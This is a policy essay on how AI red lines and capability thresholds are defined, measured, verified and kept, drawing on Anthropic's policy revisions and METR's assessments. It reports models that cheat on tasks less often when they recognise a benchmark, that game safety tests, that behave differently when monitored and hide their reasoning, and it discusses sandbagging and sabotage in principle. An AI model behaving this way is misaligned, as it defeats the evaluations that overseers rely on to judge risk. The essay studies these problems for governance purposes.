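If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, 3.7 × 10^24 after three and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. A law that still prohibited only training runs above 10^26 FLOP would then let developers use up to 81 times as much compute as the capability required. Inspectors could measure compliance as easily as before, but developers could comply and still reach the dangerous capability.

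Regulators could lower the limit by two-thirds every year, but they would have to know how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halves each year, it will take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP after four years. If the requirement falls to a quarter each year, it will take 3.9 × 10^23. That is a 16-fold difference, so a schedule fixed in advance could soon become far too strict or too lax. A falling limit also affects more people, because many more organisations can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP than one of 10^26.

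Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly. They point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without Parliament's full approval. Their panel would use a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. A compute trigger would then depend on tests too, but these would only have to compare models' general ability, which is easier than establishing whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon.

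### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A law could, for example, forbid developers from releasing any model that answers more than 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. Such a law would be precise and easy to apply, but a model might score above the threshold without being able to guide anyone through laboratory work.

A developer can also game a benchmark by testing with little effort, which lowers the score. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic ran some tests without basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company disclosed this and thought the effect was probably small. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could leave out the same techniques on purpose.

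Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, explaining that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. A company can deal with this by letting its staff choose the tests. Governments that want a treaty to last for decades have a harder problem, because they can rarely agree on amendments as quickly as researchers improve the tests.

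### Described capabilities

If drafters describe the dangerous ability in words, testers can change their methods without changing the rule. Karnofsky calls such triggers "tripwire capabilities" and chose his six candidates by five criteria:

- A model with the capability would pose a plausible threat to society.
- Reducing the threat could require difficult safeguards. If the safeguards were quick and cheap, developers could simply adopt them as soon as the risk seemed plausible.
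- Without those safeguards, the potential damage would be very high, even after society had responded. AI that helps criminals commit fraud might fail this test, because banks could improve their defences after the first cases.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

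The six candidates, with the tests he suggests for the less familiar ones, are:

- **Basic chemical and biological weapons.** The model can coach a nonexpert through producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
- **Advanced chemical and biological weapons.** The model can raise moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023. Testers could give people with some expertise safe tasks that normally require a leading specialist. Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.
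- **Persuasion.** The model can make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example by changing more votes per dollar. Researchers could compare conversations with the model to traditional advertising in a randomised trial.
- **Cyber operations.** The model can bring a moderately resourced state's remote hacking up to the level of the best intelligence services. Experts could use it to attack organisations that had agreed to take part.
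- **Software vulnerabilities.** The model can dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown flaws. Testers could give it to specialists and see how much faster they work.
- **AI research and development.** The model can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or can otherwise dramatically speed up AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

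Karnofsky drew up the list after talking to company staff, government AI safety institutes and specialists, and after roughly estimating the possible damage. He presented it as a sketch and thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some others. The damage criterion is hard for outsiders to apply because he did not publish detailed estimates. But his criteria explain why a capability belongs on the list, an explanation mostly missing from the companies' own documents.

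The dates in these descriptions matter because they fix the comparison at 2023. If testers instead compared each new model with the models already available, every model might add only a little, and developers could reach a dangerous level without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same year in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

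Anthropic's changes to that threshold also show how more specific wording can help testers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covered models that could "significantly help" teams such as moderately resourced groups with expert support. Since May 2026, the threshold has instead covered models that would let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Testers can at least try to identify what those specialists know and check whether the model can supply it.

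Even so, a developer can interpret a description in its own favour. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare it, and GovAI report that Anthropic cited this problem when it rewrote the policy.

### Risk estimates, incidents and panels

A rule could instead limit risk directly, for example by forbidding any release that would raise the yearly probability of a million deaths by more than a stated amount. In principle this tracks the danger best, because it accounts for safeguards and society's defences as well as the model's abilities. Nuclear engineers have estimated risk this way since the 1970s, by breaking an accident down into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining the results.

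Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and argued that these methods do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for anyone to make a comparable list. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

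One proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each step depends on earlier ones. For example, an attacker who cannot grow a pathogen cannot release it. Analysts can update the network as evidence arrives, but experts struggle to supply reliable probabilities, and their errors multiply. If an attack has four steps, and reasonable estimates for each differ by a factor of three, estimates for the whole attack can differ by a factor of 81. A developer could therefore get a result below the limit by choosing the optimistic estimate for every step, without any single choice looking unreasonable.

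Using incidents as triggers involves much less guesswork. Governments could agree to restrict a type of model if someone used one in an attack that caused more than $10 billion in damage, roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack cost in 2017 according to an estimate cited by Karnofsky. But investigators would still have to establish that the model made a difference, and its developer would have a strong incentive to dispute this. More importantly, the rule takes effect only after the first disaster. Incidents therefore work best as triggers for dangers such as fraud, where small cases are likely to come before large ones, and poorly for engineered pandemics, where the first case might also be the worst.

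A panel can consider all these kinds of evidence and respond to dangers that the drafters did not foresee. Anthropic's current policy arguably needs a panel, because it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of passing a list of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. The panel's findings would depend heavily on who appoints it and what the developer lets it see. If the panel works by consensus, a single member could block a finding, as a single state can at the review conferences on biological weapons.

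| Trigger | Does it track the danger? | Is it easy to measure? | Is it hard to game? | How much warning does it give? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well as algorithms improve | Yes | Partly: developers can gain ability without adding compute | The most, since it applies before training |
| Benchmark score | Loosely | Yes | No: weak testing lowers the score | Some, if the test is easier than the dangerous task |
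| Described capability | Well | No | Partly: developers can dispute the wording | Some, if testing starts early |
| Estimated risk | Best in principle | No | No: the result depends on many assumptions | Some, if the estimate comes before release |
| Incident | Well, for harm that has happened | Partly: the role of AI may be unclear | Partly: companies may hide or dispute incidents | None before the first case |
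| Panel's judgement | As well as its evidence allows | Yes, once the panel rules | Depends on its independence | Depends on when it meets |

### The AI R&D threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its AI R&D threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024. In March 2025 it set two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

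The lower level at least described a job, so testers could give a model the kinds of tasks a junior researcher does. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached this level, and said doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it replaced both levels with a single threshold, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to GovAI, Anthropic had already used this as its working definition of the higher level. The change therefore removed the lower level, which a model would have reached sooner.

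Since April 2026, the threshold has counted as crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research. The second condition matters because AI might greatly speed up research while people still do part of the work, a possibility that METR (2026) thought Anthropic's February risk report had missed.

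Whether a doubling has occurred depends on what the company measures. Anthropic's February wording could have referred to researchers' productivity or to improvement in AI itself, and the company clarified in April that it meant the latter. In its illustration, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. Two such years compressed into one would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

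Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. If compute still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so faster work does not produce an equal increase in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Measured against a normal year:

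*speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)*

If experimental compute follows its normal path, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. Under the same model, if they work only twice as fast, algorithmic progress becomes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Effective compute then grows about 14-fold in a year (3 × 3^1.4), a growth rate only about 20 per cent above normal. An AI model that doubled every researcher's output would cross the threshold on one reading of the February wording but fall far short on the other.

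Cotra allows for a somewhat smaller acceleration in algorithms and gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten, because researchers who work faster use up the easy discoveries faster. Both figures are rough. If labour matters more than experimental compute, a smaller increase in productivity would be enough.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Karnofsky compared progress with 2022–2024, when investment was high and good data were available. Anthropic's February threshold used 2018–2024. In April Anthropic switched to the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July it also required progress to be double the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

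For example, suppose the average rate of progress for 2018–2024 was 1 and the fastest earlier stretch ran at 1.5. Suppose also that progress today would run at 0.8 without help from AI, perhaps because companies are adding chips more slowly, but actually runs at 1.8.

| Version of the threshold | Baseline | Rate needed | Crossed at 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Average for 2018–2024: 1 | 2 | No |
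| April 2026 | Expected rate without AI: 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes |
| July 2026 | Expected rate without AI: 0.8, and fastest earlier rate: 1.5 | 3 | No |

Anthropic explained that it wanted the AI R&D threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It did not want the threshold to apply if AI progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because the trend might simply continue. This aim is coherent, but it leaves out the danger that AI systems could be doing most of a company's research, with many opportunities to sabotage it, while overall progress stayed level. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage, but under its current policy only the AI R&D threshold can require a delay.

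The company must also decide how much of any acceleration to credit to AI. Its policy requires the doubling to be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation and not to more staff, more compute or other causes. Suppose the rate of progress rises from 1 to 2, with AI accounting for 0.4 of the increase and new data centres for 0.6. Someone could reasonably call AI's 40 per cent share substantial. But if the rule required AI to double the rate by itself, an increase from 1 to 1.4 would fall well short. The baseline already depends partly on this judgement, because estimating how fast progress would have been without AI requires a view of how much AI contributed.

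These ambiguities became important in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The threshold of 2 lies well inside the estimate's range of about 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold, although the company had just said that it "may imminently meet" it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than progress observed from current models. The policy allows this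 because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided over red lines, which are limits that, if crossed, should prompt a major response from developers or governments.

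The interviewers invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal contacts, and did not choose them at random. The results are therefore a poor guide to how common each view is, but they show which objections occur to people who know the field well.

A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that worries people. A benchmark score is concrete, but a model might exceed it without starting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. When Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change people's minds, the answers included 10,000 lines of correct code, tasks that take a person 40 hours, a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, and companies no longer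 needing researchers. A model could pass some of these milestones years before others.

The participants also worried about timing. A former company researcher warned that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A researcher still at a leading company thought AI might reach any threshold set for the near future without causing much trouble. This person's employer might benefit from having no such limits, but some evidence supports the view. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help did not require stronger safeguards at the level it had originally chosen as a trigger.

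Fixed lines will sometimes stop harmless work, but a company cannot easily talk its way past them. Another former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". More flexible rules can match the danger more closely, if someone trustworthy interprets them.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Their suggestions included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated AI research and more information about the models companies use internally. Such reports would give regulators much of the evidence needed to apply a prohibition, but they cannot replace one because they would not stop anyone. Governments could require the reports before agreeing on where a red line should be.

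### Early warnings and safety margins

If the evidence is imprecise, drafters can set the trigger below the level they fear, for example by adding an early-warning threshold with a milder duty. When Anthropic stopped treating self-copying as a trigger for stronger safeguards, it kept the ability as a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards.

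A developer can use the cheap tests that Karnofsky describes to decide when to prepare an expensive limit eval. It can put off the eval while its models fail these tests, and start preparing it as soon as a model passes.

The other approach is a safety margin, which moves the main trigger. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards only while a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. This wording avoids the false precision of the company's earlier sixfold margin, but it lets the company decide what distance is sufficient.

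Even a measurable margin will not last long if progress is fast. At the normal rate in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so a developer would use up a sixfold margin in about ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, the developer would have about five months to finish its tests and build any missing safeguards. An acceleration in AI research therefore shortens the warning a developer gets from every other capability threshold. This is a strong reason to set the AI R&D threshold early, even if automated research seems less frightening than biological weapons.

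A wide margin also restricts more models that would have turned out to be harmless, so the prematurity objection still applies, though less strongly. Drafters can limit this problem by making the duties stricter in stages, with more testing at the first sign of a capability, better security as it becomes likely, and a halt only near the dangerous level. Anthropic's policy says that earlier and more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

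METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because a warning that came only once the risk was high would be too late. A company under commercial pressure may still be tempted to treat the low risk as proof that the warning was a false alarm.

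## Who can tell that a threshold has been crossed, and how?

Before a capability threshold can restrict anyone, someone has to measure the capability, outsiders have to be able to check the measurement, and someone with authority has to declare the threshold met. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A developer might measure a model accurately but keep the result secret, or publish an alarming result that nobody is required to act on.

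### Why a failed test does not prove inability

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. The model might succeed with a better prompt, more time to reason, a web browser or a little extra training. Someone who steals the weights can try all of these for months, while a developer preparing a launch may have only weeks. A failure is therefore good evidence of inability only if the testers tried about as hard as later users will.

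Outsiders may have to rely partly on what the developer tells them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

Models can now also recognise many tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, though the experiment took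 a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

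Chinese models showed almost no awareness of being tested until early 2026, but within a few months they had nearly caught up with American ones, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) added that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. Models sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Some could also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Testers often read this reasoning for signs that a model suspects a test, so they may have less evidence of this.

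These studies concern cheating, safety choices and monitoring, and do not show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability. But a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test could in principle do badly on purpose. Developers can look for this by comparing tests with ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This works for everyday tasks, but for making biological weapons, developers have no ordinary use to compare with the tests.

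### Why a passed test may not prove danger

Passing a test can overstate a model's ability, because a test is usually simpler than the work it represents. In 2025 METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer. Models have improved greatly since then, but written biology tests still have this weakness.

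Anthropic ran into this problem with biological weapons. By February 2026, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that these tests did not provide a strong argument that it was high either, and called this a "zone of ambiguity". To get better evidence, the company supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which involves practical laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous.

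A trial of this kind might not settle the matter. Suppose that 80 novices attempt a harmless task that resembles part of the work of making a weapon, and that half of them may use a model. Four of the 40 without the model succeed, and eight of the 40 with it. The observed success rate is twice as high with the model, at 20 per cent rather than 10, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The model may have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than tripled them. Halving this uncertainty would take four times as many novices, all of whom would need supervision in a laboratory. Even if the result were precise, experts would still argue about how closely the harmless task resembled the real one.

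Laboratory trials are also slow. Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished. In the company's illustration of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, the results of a six-month trial would apply to a model with a third of the effective compute of the newest ones, or a ninth if progress were twice as fast.

The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial shows that last year's model could coach a novice, this year's probably can too, so the finding still justifies a restriction. But a finding that last year's model could not do so is weak evidence about its successors. A rule could give reassuring results an expiry date, after which the developer would have to test again or act as though its model had met the threshold.

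Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by adopting the safeguards anyway, which was sensible for its own models. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and the ambiguity was a bigger problem for that goal. As Anthropic acknowledged, a company that is not sure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to accept restrictions.

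In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates the 50 per cent point by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. If a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate this length well. With its current tasks, METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. Most of the tasks involve software, and all are meant to be self-contained with clear criteria for success, so they also leave out much of what researchers do. Evaluators are therefore losing precision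 as companies approach the AI R&D threshold.

### What outsiders can check

If tests cannot settle the question, outsiders need to see the rest of the developer's evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR reviewed the report and thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the other evidence, including internal research tests and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but ordinary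 readers could not check it.

Later that year Anthropic gave METR much more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the resulting assessment, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

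METR's headline estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, combined several kinds of evidence. The main public evidence was the company's version of an index that merges many benchmark scores into one number. The result depended heavily on how METR analysed it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
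| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they applied to other work.

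METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. This would satisfy a rule requiring a doubling to be "substantially attributable" to AI, but would fall slightly short of a rule requiring AI to double the pace by itself. METR's baseline also differed from the one in Anthropic's threshold, and even this unusually detailed investigation could not clearly establish whether the threshold had been crossed.

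The public cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. The evidence most relevant to an AI R&D threshold will therefore often be the most dangerous to publish. METR could say where its conclusions depended on hidden material, and it listed the topics, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of what might slow the research down. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

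Readers therefore have to consider how independent METR is. METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. None of this suggests that the estimate was wrong, but the withdrawal shows that Anthropic could still decide which questions METR could answer.

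Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the company sound further from a threshold of 2 than its own staff thought it might be.

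Outsiders, including regulators, could also miss an acceleration already under way inside the company if they test only released models. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are consistent with one model having brought a sudden jump while progress otherwise continued at its old rate. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

METR's assessment is an example of embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work within a company for a time. OpenAI has agreed to a smaller version with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the terms of the six-week project, which starts in early December. Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model finds a way to score well without doing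 the task properly. They may use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI can reject evaluators, deny their requests for extra access, and ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This restriction would be serious if the project were checking an AI R&D threshold, because a company can use such a model to speed up its research without releasing it. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a board committee that oversees safety will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over the company's managers will see the evidence even if the public does not.

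Anthropic's policy now provides for outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must see the reports with little or no redaction and have no major conflicts of interest, and their review will be public. But Anthropic appoints them, and they assess its reasoning without deciding whether it may go ahead.

### Who should declare the threshold met?

A developer that decides whether its own threshold has been crossed has a reason to wait for more evidence, because it pays for a pause while other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in damage, of which the company would bear $20 billion through lawsuits and lost business. If the company considers only its own losses, it should pause when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds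 25 per cent (5 ÷ 20). If it considers everyone's losses, it should pause above 5 per cent (5 ÷ 100). Customers would also lose something from a pause, which would raise the 5 per cent figure, but probably not to 25 per cent.

This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies. Staff choose which tests to run, how to analyse them and how much weight to give a borderline answer, and the table of METR's estimates shows how much such choices can matter. Staff have more room to make a convenient judgement when the results are more ambiguous.

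A company may also have reasons to declare that it has crossed a threshold. It may want to impress investors with the power of its models, or hope that an alarming announcement will bring regulation that also binds its rivals. In its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its AI R&D threshold, on the basis of expected progress. By then, however, meeting the threshold required a delay in only two narrow situations, so the declaration is weak evidence that a company would declare a threshold met if doing so were certain to stop its work.

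A regulator would not lose revenue by declaring a threshold met, and lawmakers could give it the power to demand evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. A regulator with a permanent power to demand evidence would not have to negotiate access each time. The work would not be very expensive either. METR's staff spent about 27 person-weeks on site. Inspecting six developers at that depth every three months would take about thirteen full-time specialists, though recruiting people with the right skills might be a bigger obstacle than their salaries.

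The greater difficulty is that governments have their own interests. A government that sees AI as a contest with a foreign rival may be as reluctant to stop its leading AI company as the company is to stop itself. Anthropic complained in February that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that US federal discussions of safety had made little progress.

A panel of outside experts could face less commercial and political pressure. It would need members who understand frontier research but do not expect to work for the companies they judge, and the job offer to a member of METR's team suggests that such people may be hard to find. When the evidence is ambiguous, the panel's voting rule may decide the outcome more often than the tests do. Requiring consensus makes a restriction easy to block, while letting any member start one alone leads to more false alarms.

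Evaluators could also share the work with a panel and a regulator. The evaluators would take measurements inside the company, the panel would advise on what the measurements mean, and the regulator would decide whether the threshold had been crossed and answer for that decision in court. The company would still supply evidence. Dividing the work this way would not make the evidence clearer, but it would take the decision away from the company, which would bear the losses from a pause.

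### What can states verify about each other?

A regulator can order a company in its own country to open its records, but governments have no such power over each other. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can run a vast secret programme under a treaty without inspections. Proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore focus on computer chips, which inspectors can count.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system of this kind, based on an earlier proposal for a treaty against superintelligence. States would prohibit training runs above a compute limit and move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. They would also track new chips to ensure they went only to monitored sites. Tracking production is feasible because a few factories make almost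 all advanced chips, and most existing computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

The compute used in a training run depends on quantities that inspectors can estimate:

*total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and developers use 40 per cent of this capacity. In 100 days, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 chips about 3.5 × 10^25, and eight chips less than 3 × 10^22. Inspectors who can see the large clusters can therefore rule out a very large training run without searching every office with a few chips.

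They would still have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which the agreement would allow. Ideally, monitoring equipment would do this without revealing much else about the work. If states did not trust the equipment, they could show each other everything their chips were doing. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let rivals confirm that the power was off, but they would then lose the benefits of the models they already had.

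Some chips would go undetected, because smugglers leave few records and governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres. A conditional prohibition could make this worse by giving states advance notice. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips to keep a hidden capability. States would therefore need to start counting chips well before the prohibition is triggered.

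Counting chips reveals very little about what a model can do. An inspector from a rival state might confirm that a training run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and still not know whether the model could coach a novice through making a weapon. To find out, the inspector would have to test the model, which might expose military or commercial secrets. The inspector would also have to be sure that this was the state's most capable model and not an older one. All the difficulties of testing a cooperative company's model would remain, and the state would have more reason than the company to hide what its model can do.

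In an agreement between states, even a perfect capability test might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can promise to delete it but cannot prove that no copies remain. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so after training, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. This is a strong argument for treaties to use a compute limit that takes effect before training instead of a capability threshold that can be tested only afterwards.

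Better algorithms would still make a compute limit less effective over time, and nobody knows how quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention. Inspectors could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled developer might evade both measures.

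For this reason Barnett's system would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such research is much harder to observe than a data centre, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and files. States could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract notice. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and if AI systems did the research themselves, watching human scientists would reveal far less. A rival government would therefore find the AI R&D threshold the hardest to check, and a state that had secretly crossed it could also weaken the compute limit faster than outsiders expected.

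## Have AI developers kept their promises when thresholds came near?

Developers have a better record of adding safeguards near a threshold than of keeping promises to stop. Anthropic has the longest record and has disclosed some of its lapses. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required an amendment first.

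Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right. It then doubled the permitted gap between rounds of tests to six months, because testing every three months left staff too little time to improve their methods. The longer gap may have produced better tests, but Anthropic later again relaxed a rule it had found hard to keep.

### The first safeguards take effect

In spring 2025 Anthropic changed its policy twice shortly before it first had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The commitment would have required it to decide how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it built an ASL-3 one. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

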